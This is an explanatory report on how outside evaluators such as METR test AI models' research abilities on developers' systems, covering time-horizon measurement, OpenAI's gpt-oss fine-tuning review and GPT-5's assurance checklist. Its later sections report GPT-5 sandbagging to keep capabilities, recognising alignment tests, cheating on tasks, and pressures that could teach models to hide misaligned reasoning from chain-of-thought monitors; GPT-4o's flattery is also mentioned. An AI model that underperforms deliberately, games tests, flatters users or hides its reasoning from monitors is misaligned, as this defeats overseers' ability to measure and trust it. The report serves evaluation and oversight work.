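# Testing AI systems' ability to do AI research inside the developer, with outside evaluators overseeing

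## Why these tests run on the developer's machines

AI research, often called AI research and development, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes designing training methods, writing their code, running experiments on large numbers of chips and deciding what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now give part of this work to those models. How much of it a model can do matters for safety as well as business, because a model that speeds up AI research leaves everyone less time to prepare for the next one. Many developers have also promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, and a developer may set a danger threshold for a model's ability to do AI research on its own.

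Some tests of AI research ability give a model a research task and score the result. Others measure how much AI already contributes to the work inside a company. An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that runs, directs or reviews such tests. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A developer-hosted test is one that runs on the developer's own computers, whoever designs or directs it. Early tests did not need to be developer-hosted, and their history explains much of why later ones do.

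### Eight-hour tasks and the time horizon

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, consists of seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each designed to take a skilled human eight hours. According to Lrytas' *Kas kelis mėnesius DI išmoksta atlikti dvigubai sudėtingesnes užduotis* (2025), one task is to optimise a GPU kernel, a small program that runs directly on a graphics chip. Software scores every attempt. Human experts work on the same tasks, and the average score of their runs that lasted seven to nine hours is the target for AI agents. A nonprofit can run tasks of this size, and METR ran these itself.

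*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with 97 software tasks from another METR collection and 66 very short ones, some of which take a person one second. The paper used this suite to derive METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually works several times faster than the person.

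To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time people take to do the task, normally the geometric mean of the successful human attempts. The fit gives β and h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task takes people exactly h, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted success rate is σ(0), or one half, so h is the time horizon. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

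On this measure, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. The headline count is over 800 human attempts, but only 286 of these were successful attempts at RE-Bench and the longer software tasks, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. These problems weaken any claim that a model can do "two hours of work". They affect the trend less, because an error in the human times shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

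Saturation has been the more pressing problem. The curve can estimate h only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it barely did. METR had just moved to a larger suite and re-estimated 14 models on it (METR, 2026). Even so, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, was 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out. With so few failures to fit, choices in the analysis began to affect the results. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but barely changed those of older models (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An eight-hour RE-Bench task is well below that limit. Anthropic's in-house tests of research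 ability also became saturated.

METR responded by using longer tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also mentions the difficulty of measurement. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. For the update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

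So the tasks that outsiders can build and score with few resources are mostly tasks that models already do well. It remains uncertain how well models perform in research as a company practises it, with large experiments, the newest models and goals that nobody has written down clearly. Outsiders lack the computing power, models and records they would need to study this.

### Compute, unreleased models and confidential records

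Money is the plainest limit on testing outside the developer, though some informative tests are still affordable. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, describes *shadow evaluations*, in which agents received the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both. This is a serious test of research judgment on a small budget, but it cannot show whether an agent could improve the training of a large model. An idea that works in a small run may fail in a big one, so developers try their improvements at scale before adopting them.

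Suppose one trial of AI-assisted research uses 1,000 GPUs, the chips on which AI models train, for two weeks. That is 1,000 × 14 × 24 = 336,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $840,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. To learn whether the AI's help made a difference, an evaluator also needs to run the experiment without it, which brings the total to $1.68 million. Repeating the comparison to rule out luck would cost more. A developer already has the chips and can lend them for two weeks by postponing other work.

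Even with unlimited money, an outside evaluator could rent only models that are on sale. Developers use their newest models internally before release, and those models matter most for the pace of research. Public versions are also poor substitutes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits can keep an evaluator from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Developers are reluctant to let an unreleased model out of their hands, because a copy would be worth stealing and some of the outputs evaluators want would let a skilled reader work out the model's size and architecture. Running the tests on the developer's servers means the model doesn't have to leave them.

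Another reason is that evaluators use information that exists only inside the company. For a study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, for example, the company gave METR data on training and computing, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

OpenAI has published the clearest example of a measurement that only a developer can make. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) examines tasks that the company's own researchers gave to AI agents. For tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, 35% when they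 launched them, and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users.

These are real tasks that somebody wanted done, which no benchmark can offer, but the results are hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not isolate an improvement in the models. The figures understate progress if people hand over harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if people learn which jobs to keep for themselves. For OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report had involved at least one human intervention,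 which a plain success rate does not show. OpenAI updated its method before November and counted unaided successes.

Outsiders cannot determine why AI agents do so much better on METR's tasks than inside OpenAI. On METR's tasks the best models reach a horizon of about a week, while inside OpenAI, agents fail more than half of the jobs that take two to four hours. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He may be right, but part of the gap could arise because METR times people who are new to the code. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few of METR's internal software fixes to contractors, the contractors took five to eighteen times as long as the regular maintainers. At that ratio, forty hours for a newcomer is between two and eight hours for an insider, which is where OpenAI's two bands lie. Whether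 this explanation holds depends on whose speed OpenAI assumed when it estimated the human time, and on what the tasks were. To find out, someone would have to read the sessions, which OpenAI has.

### What the host controls

A developer that hosts a test may control many of the decisions behind the result, as well as the chips. METR's own procedure involves many such decisions. METR first connects the model to a harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns (METR calls this a *scaffold*). It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, picks the harness that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. This is elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, whether through prompts, harness, budget or further training. METR then launches the real test, with six independent runs per task and about a thousand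 in all, each with a limit on time and on tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Afterwards, people check runs that look like cheating and consider whether the token limit was too tight. The process usually takes one to two weeks or longer.

Each of these choices can change the score. So can the configuration, which is everything that determines how a model ran: the checkpoint (the model's saved state at one moment of its training), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's), the safeguards, the tools, the reasoning setting and the token limit. Two checkpoints of the "same" model can behave differently. When METR tests a public model on its own infrastructure, it makes most of these decisions and keeps the logs. In a developer-hosted test, the developer makes some of them, and how many depends on the arrangement.

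### Running, directing, observing, reviewing

An outside evaluator can take part in several ways, and real arrangements mix them. It may run the test itself, using its own tasks and harness and reading every transcript, though it still has to trust the developer about which checkpoint is being tested. It may instead direct the test, which suits work that involves training a model on a large cluster. The evaluator then specifies the experiment, the developer's engineers carry it out, and the evaluator has to establish what they did. It may also observe a test that the developer designs and runs, asking questions and perhaps seeing the attempts that failed. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with its equipment and internal access, may be well placed to do this. Or the evaluator may review the records after the test, in which case its conclusions can be no better than the files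 it receives.

Developers themselves sort outside assessment by its purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists three functions:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. The assessor may replicate tests, examine whether the methods measure what they should, or follow the whole argument from evidence to conclusion.
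- Robustness means testing the same safety claims with methods of the assessor's own choosing. The Forum names METR's work on autonomous AI research as an example.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

The purpose of an outside assessment is easy to confuse with its form, and the difference affects how much a result can prove. An outsider who supplies a specialised test for the developer's internal use does useful work but does not confirm any result. Methods of confirmation also catch different errors. The Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot detect mistakes that occur only when the test runs, and that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. Replication would detect many such mistakes. The Forum recommends it for surprising or borderline results, such as when a developer's model falls just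 short of a danger threshold for autonomous AI research. But replication may require a nearly identical model and a complete record of the original procedure, including exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Forum admits that these are often hard to obtain. Some infrastructure cannot be shared securely at all. For a large training experiment, replication is therefore the most convincing check but also the hardest for an outsider to carry out alone.

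How much access an evaluator should get is a separate question. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it closely. The most detailed proposal, by Charnock and colleagues, divides access into the model, information about it, and time, and sets three levels, each of which includes the one before.

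| Level | Access to the model | Information that bears on test results | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts); checkpoints; versions without training to refuse harmful requests | System prompt and tools; the developer's assertions about its internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data; control over sampling; the probabilities the model assigns to each next token | Settings used when the model runs; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
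| AL3 | The model's internal states and training signals; further training towards a goal the evaluator defines | Design of the harness; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

In practice, outside evaluators have had less access than even the lowest level calls for. They had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried the access to a closed model's internals that AL3 provides. They argue that developers could offer AL2 immediately, since the remaining security risks are small and other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements and separation of duties.

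Charnock and colleagues wrote the scheme for dangerous capabilities in general. None of its three levels includes a computing budget or records of how the developer's staff use the model in their work, both of which matter for testing AI research. An evaluator with everything in the bottom row of the table could still be unable to pay for the two-week experiment or to check OpenAI's 46% figure.

The levels do help with three questions that any developer-hosted test has to answer. The first is whether the test used the right model in the right configuration. A developer may keep training a model during the evaluation, so the tested version may differ from the one it later releases or uses in its own research. To check this, the evaluator needs an identifiable checkpoint and a full list of settings, but at present it usually has to accept the developer's statement about both.

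A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that nobody found the prompt, harness or budget that would have brought it out. The agents in the Princeton study left more than half of their allowance for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it up. The team attributed this to the agents' poor awareness of their resources. A harness that pushed them to continue might have produced better papers or only longer ones, but nobody can know without trying it. The developer often knows best how to get the most out of its model, but it may also have reasons to prefer a low score.

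A company's reported results may not match what happened. The company can repeat a test and publish only the run it likes, or report only how the model performed with its safeguards switched on. An evaluator who receives only a summary cannot tell whether it covers every run. Charnock and colleagues recommend full internal reports and transcripts, and lasting access to the same model so that others can repeat the runs.

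## Outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss training experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or alter the models on their own machines. Before the release, OpenAI ran expensive training experiments on the larger model to estimate how dangerous someone else could make it. Outside reviewers criticised the method, but none of them repeated the training. The experiments focused on biology and cybersecurity rather than AI research, but the arrangement is relevant here because a large test of AI research ability would raise the same problem of cost.

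A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI did so in 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users can also train away the model's refusals, so a test of the released version alone would understate what it can be used for.

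### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Unlike prompting, this method of elicitation changes the model itself. It can stop the model from refusing requests, familiarize it with a tool, and give it practice at a skill.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss training experiments. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The first stage rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability. OpenAI then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity. Testing the model both after the first stage and at the end helps show how much of a gain came from lost refusals and how much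 from new skill.

In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing, but it still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough to be noise. The original model had never refused those tasks, and most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

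The fine-tuned versions scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every test. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level that calls for stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, the category closest to AI research. Wallace and colleagues did no fine-tuning for this category because they judged that the model was far from High and that a little more training was unlikely to make it a much better agent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports only ordinary tests in this category. On one that required reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, the model scored two percentage points below the company's o4-mini. The cybersecurity result gives the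 decision some support, since the model's general weaknesses as an agent held it back there and training helped little. But nobody fine-tuned the model for AI research tasks, so OpenAI has measured only its default performance on them and has no worst-case estimate.

A worst-case estimate would also be harder to obtain for AI research. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines how to recover abilities that a model hides by deliberately performing badly. Training on examples of the task itself worked best, while training away refusals was not enough. Training on examples requires good ones, and reinforcement learning requires at least a reliable way to grade attempts, but open-ended research often has neither. A model might also perform well where it detects that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere.

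Fine-tuning can reveal an ability a model already has or create a new one. For an open-weight release, this distinction does not matter, because an attacker can do either. An evaluator who wants to know what a company's internal model can do today has to separate the two, since a higher score after weeks of training may reflect an ability the model has only just learned.

### What the reviewers saw and recommended

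OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI agents' hacking abilities. METR (2025) published a summary of its part that October. OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that bore on catastrophic risk, improved the elicitation or added evaluations, and were feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's abilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

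The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test runs. The preliminary results and transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to rehearse the procedure. After reading these materials, the reviewers questioned the researchers in an hour-long session, then submitted their recommendations. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss-120b experiments in light of that advice.

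The review took place while the design could still change, which is when the Frontier Model Forum considers method reviews most valuable. This timing also meant that METR based its advice on a rehearsal with a different model. METR judged what OpenAI did next from the company's explanations and the published paper.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out eight.

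| Kind of recommendation | Urgent: carried out / made | All: carried out / made |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 / 1 | 2 / 6 |
| Mitigations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 8 / 17 |

OpenAI was much more willing to improve its training than to add tests. The most useful recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations, so a model's classification could depend on ProtocolQA alone. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the model on material more like it. OpenAI fixed an earlier version that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added training data in which the model had to find deliberate errors. gpt-oss-120b still fell short,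 but the result was more informative than before because the model had now practised the skill being tested.

It is unclear how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. The company lists the extra training data among its responses to the reviewers, while Wallace and colleagues attribute it to a weakness they found in their initial experiments. Both explanations may be true. Comparing the early draft with the final paper might settle the matter, but OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its summary, and METR removed a reference to differences between the two versions at OpenAI's request. METR says its conclusions did not change.

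OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five between them, yet they would have to account for six of the urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping requests or sorted them differently. OpenAI also counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight.

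OpenAI gave reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

- One was to use a stronger harness, which generates several attempts and picks the best, in all evaluations. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in part and expected little from a full rerun. Its cybersecurity results support that, since the technique produced only minor gains there.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a safety signal that no other test supplied. But if a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, keeping ProtocolQA also made that classification harder to reach, since it was the only one of the four on which o3 had fallen short.
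- The third was to estimate what someone could do by using an open model for the requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little. That is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves the reviewer's question about real misuse unanswered.

OpenAI only partly met METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It first described a "holistic process" that weighs test results with other evidence. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. A reviewer therefore could not check how OpenAI got from the paper's scores to its conclusion, even if they accepted every score.

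### What a write-up cannot show

METR found weaknesses in the training recipe, but a review of methods cannot catch mistakes in how OpenAI carried out the training. If a bug had rewarded the wrong behaviour, or a run had stopped too early, the description of the method would be the same, and readers would take the low score as evidence of low ability.

The cybersecurity experiment shows why this matters in practice. Training barely raised the scores, which could mean that the model was already near the limit of its ability or that the training was ineffective. Wallace and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They describe the general failures they saw and report that three other elicitation methods each added no more than four percentage points, so a single bug is unlikely to explain all the results. But all of this evidence comes from the team that ran the training. When a reviewer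 asked OpenAI to verify its fine-tuning performance, the company consulted its own researchers about the best settings and changed some of them, which was sensible engineering but gave outsiders no new evidence.

Missing runs are even harder to detect, and a low score favoured OpenAI's planned release. There is no evidence that OpenAI left out an inconvenient run, but the reviewers had no way to tell if it had. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but peer review has the same limitation because referees do not normally repeat expensive training runs.

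The effort behind the result is also hard to check. Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with a seven-figure dollar computing budget. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, one million dollars buys 400,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of the 2.1 million that OpenAI needed to train gpt-oss-120b. That is a demanding standard, but it describes the attacker's budget, not what OpenAI spent on the tests. Wallace and colleagues do disclose that their training data was limited, that their harness was simple, and that they did not restore the hazardous material they had filtered out of the original training, so readers can weigh those weaknesses. The assumption about the attacker also limits the finding, since METR was not asked about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

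Besides reviewing documents, SecureBio ran its own biology tests on the finished model, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 but was less reliable than o3. These tests are the strongest outside evidence in the case, but they could not establish that OpenAI had trained the model as well as it could, since the results could be accurate even if the training had gone wrong.

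A smaller gap is that Wallace and colleagues ran their experiments on a near-final checkpoint, not the released model. They describe the two as similar in ability but warn that their figures are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the release version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. METR's review belongs near the bottom of such a scale. It provides good evidence that the plan was sound but much weaker evidence that OpenAI carried it out as described.

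### Could outsiders have run the experiments?

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI argues that outside evaluators could not have run the gpt-oss training experiments themselves, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. It says independent runs would probably have revealed little about the worst case, so it was more productive for outsiders to examine the company's methods and evidence.

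This is a good argument against asking METR to repeat the whole project. Besides the expense, a team with weaker training methods would probably have produced a less capable model, whose lower scores could have been falsely reassuring. If the aim is to estimate what a very skilled attacker could achieve, the developer's own engineers are well suited to play the attacker.

The argument is weaker as a defence of reviewing documents alone, because outsiders can check a training run without repeating it. Using a fine-tuned model costs far less than producing one, and SecureBio's tests show that OpenAI could arrange it. The company could also have given reviewers a complete list of runs with their training logs, which would have addressed the question of omitted results without requiring a computing cluster. More demanding options include written assurances about how the tests were run, like those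 METR sought for GPT-5 that summer, and rerunning a small sample of the logged runs.

Since the release in August 2025, anyone with enough money and skill has also been able to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b and see whether it exceeds OpenAI's estimate, though without OpenAI's internal training system or fine-tuned weights, which the company kept. Such a check comes too late to reverse the release, but it could still show that the estimate was poor. Outsiders cannot do the same with a closed model used for AI research inside a company, because the starting weights never leave. OpenAI hopes to extend method review to other cases where outsiders cannot practically run the tests themselves, and in those cases the developer's records may remain the only evidence.

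## Written assurances in METR's test of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as gpt-oss, and this time METR could test the model itself. GPT-5 consists of several models and a router that sends each question to one of them. METR spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model, before the release on 7 August 2025. METR chose the tasks and scored the results, while the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also supplied all the key background information METR requested and let METR read the model's chain of thought in some tests.

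The name gpt-5-thinking can refer to more than one configuration. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints. For its own danger tests, OpenAI used a higher verbosity setting than customers could select, and it warns that this setting can change scores. Outside evaluators cannot see most such differences. METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete what METR calls an assurance checklist, a list of questions about the model and its training.

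### The score and METR's conclusions

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 30 minutes. METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure GPT-5, because there were at least seven that it never completed, and METR was confident that these failures reflected real limits in the model and not faults in the tasks. When METR moved to its larger suite in January 2026, the estimate rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes, still within the original interval.

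METR tentatively concluded from this and other evidence that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought GPT-5 was unlikely to be able to mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and copy itself outside human control.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reach. If people must still spend more than a tenth of the original working time on a job after the AI has done its part, the speed-up stays below ten however fast the model works. In its November 2025 report on a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that reviewing and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A model that fails half of its two-hour tasks needs a lot of checking. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) also describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source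 developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

OpenAI's in-house results agree. The company tested GPT-5 on 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and gave it the relevant code and experiment records. The model scored 2%.

METR's conclusion is still compatible with a large effect, since a model that doubled researchers' output would fall well short of the threshold. METR also assessed how fast researchers work, which is different from the research speed-up (how much faster AI capabilities improve) because, for example, writing code in half the time does not shorten a training run.

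METR also had to consider models that did not exist yet. Developers use their models internally before release, so by the time METR received access, the best time to act on a serious risk would already have passed. METR therefore added that its conclusions would probably hold for further development, up to an improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. That improvement multiplied the time horizon by 1.5 on the original estimates, so another would raise it to about 3 hours 20 minutes. On the larger suite, the factor was nearly 1.8. METR later decided that defining this margin by capability was circular, because someone has to measure a future model to learn whether it falls within the margin. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it instead made a forecast for the next six months.

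### The assurance checklist

METR's conclusions depended on three assumptions: that training had not given GPT-5 an incentive to mislead its testers, that the model was not dramatically better than its predecessors at sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or sabotage, and that METR's results were consistent with what OpenAI's researchers knew. The system card summarises six of OpenAI's answers in support of these assumptions. The table sets out what would follow if each were false and how far METR could check it.

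| OpenAI's answer, in summary | If it were false | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities | The score would describe a weakened model, and further training might restore the missing ability | Little: a suppressed ability and an absent one can produce the same failures |
| No direct training pressure led the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought | A harmless-looking chain of thought would be poor evidence of honest effort | Very little: the evidence is in OpenAI's training records |
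| The measured capabilities fit the trend expected from growth in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) | The model might be much stronger than its score, and better at deception | Part: METR had its own trend of time horizons, but the compute figures were OpenAI's |
| There was no particular reason to think the chain of thought less monitorable than METR would assume | A monitor could miss sandbagging that it would have caught in earlier models | Part: METR could read the reasoning in some tests |
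| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | METR would be publishing a conclusion that OpenAI had reason to doubt | Only the results that OpenAI shared |
| OpenAI knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's staff could get far more out of the model than METR did | Part: METR could try other harnesses, but not tools it had never heard of |

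METR could test some of the answers indirectly, but it had to trust OpenAI about the training history and what the company's staff knew. When METR used an expanded checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had not independently verified the answers and had assumed they were true.

In that later test, METR also partly checked whether a different harness would get better results from the model, by trying OpenAI's own Codex harness. The model did much worse with Codex, with an estimated time horizon below an hour. This was useful evidence that METR had not missed an obvious improvement, but it could not rule out a better harness that OpenAI had not shared. On that point, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique or tool known to make a drastic difference.

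An honest answer can also be wrong. OpenAI later discovered that some of the AI graders used in training its newer models had seen the models' chains of thought, despite its policy of avoiding this. A grader that sees the reasoning may reward a model for leaving incriminating thoughts out. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader handled 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found the problem only after it built a system to scan past training runs, so anyone at the company who had earlier denied that those models' reasoning was under such pressure would have been mistaken without knowing it.

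Redwood mostly accepts OpenAI's view that the accident did little damage. Redwood puts the chance that the affected models learned to leave out signs of misaligned goals or other concerning thoughts at perhaps 3%. There is no indication that the accident affected GPT-5. But the case shows that a developer's answer about training is only as reliable as its records, and an evaluator could reasonably ask how the developer checked.

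OpenAI's answer also covers only "direct" pressure, so it could be true even if training had put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood points out that training on a model's final outputs can change its chain of thought too, and that a model trained on text from an earlier model may inherit that model's habits.

In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5 system card on how well a monitor can infer the model's behaviour from its reasoning. Across 24 test environments, GPT-5's chain of thought was on average more informative than o3's, and the model was poor at following instructions to control what it wrote there. OpenAI made these measurements itself and published them eight months after the release, but they give some support to what it had told METR about monitorability.

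### Reading the chain of thought

A model that fails a task on purpose may give the same wrong answer as one that cannot do it. But deliberate failure, or sandbagging, usually takes some planning, and a model that plans in its chain of thought leaves a record. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to search 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Automated review also caught many cases of cheating, which can inflate a score if nobody notices.

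The value of the sandbagging result depends on how much sandbagging the monitor misses. METR later tested a different monitor, based on GPT-5, and found that it caught 79% of sandbagging examples METR had produced artificially. Suppose the o4-mini monitor was equally good and GPT-5 had sandbagged in five runs. If each miss were independent, the chance of missing all five would be 0.21⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. But the misses would probably not be independent, because a model that had learned to keep such plans out of its chain of thought could get past the monitor every time. OpenAI's answer about training pressure is therefore very important.

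When METR's staff read some of the reasoning themselves, they found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, a RE-Bench task in which an agent repairs a small language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) have been shuffled. In other runs it named the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

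If a model recognizes a test, its score can understate or overstate its capability. The model could deliberately underperform, or it may score higher because it learned something about the solution from public discussion of the task. Recognition does not necessarily change the score, and METR did not find that it had lowered GPT-5's.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* examines the same problem in tests designed to provoke deception. GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples, and in 14% it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In some tests it also sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. METR's software tasks offer no obvious motive to sandbag, so the two findings are compatible, but METR's result is weak evidence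 about situations where the model would lose something by scoring high.

Apollo also corrected an inference from its earlier analysis in the system card. GPT-5 had shown less awareness of alignment tests in the samples where it acted deceptively, which suggested that it behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Apollo later found that differences between the test scenarios explained this pattern. Some scenarios produce more awareness and less deception than others, so pooling them creates a correlation even if awareness has no effect on the model's behavior. Within individual scenarios, Apollo found no consistent relationship, and in one of them awareness was associated with more deception.

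The difficulty persists with newer models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. Without the chain of thought, readers would have seen only the score, which looked reassuring.

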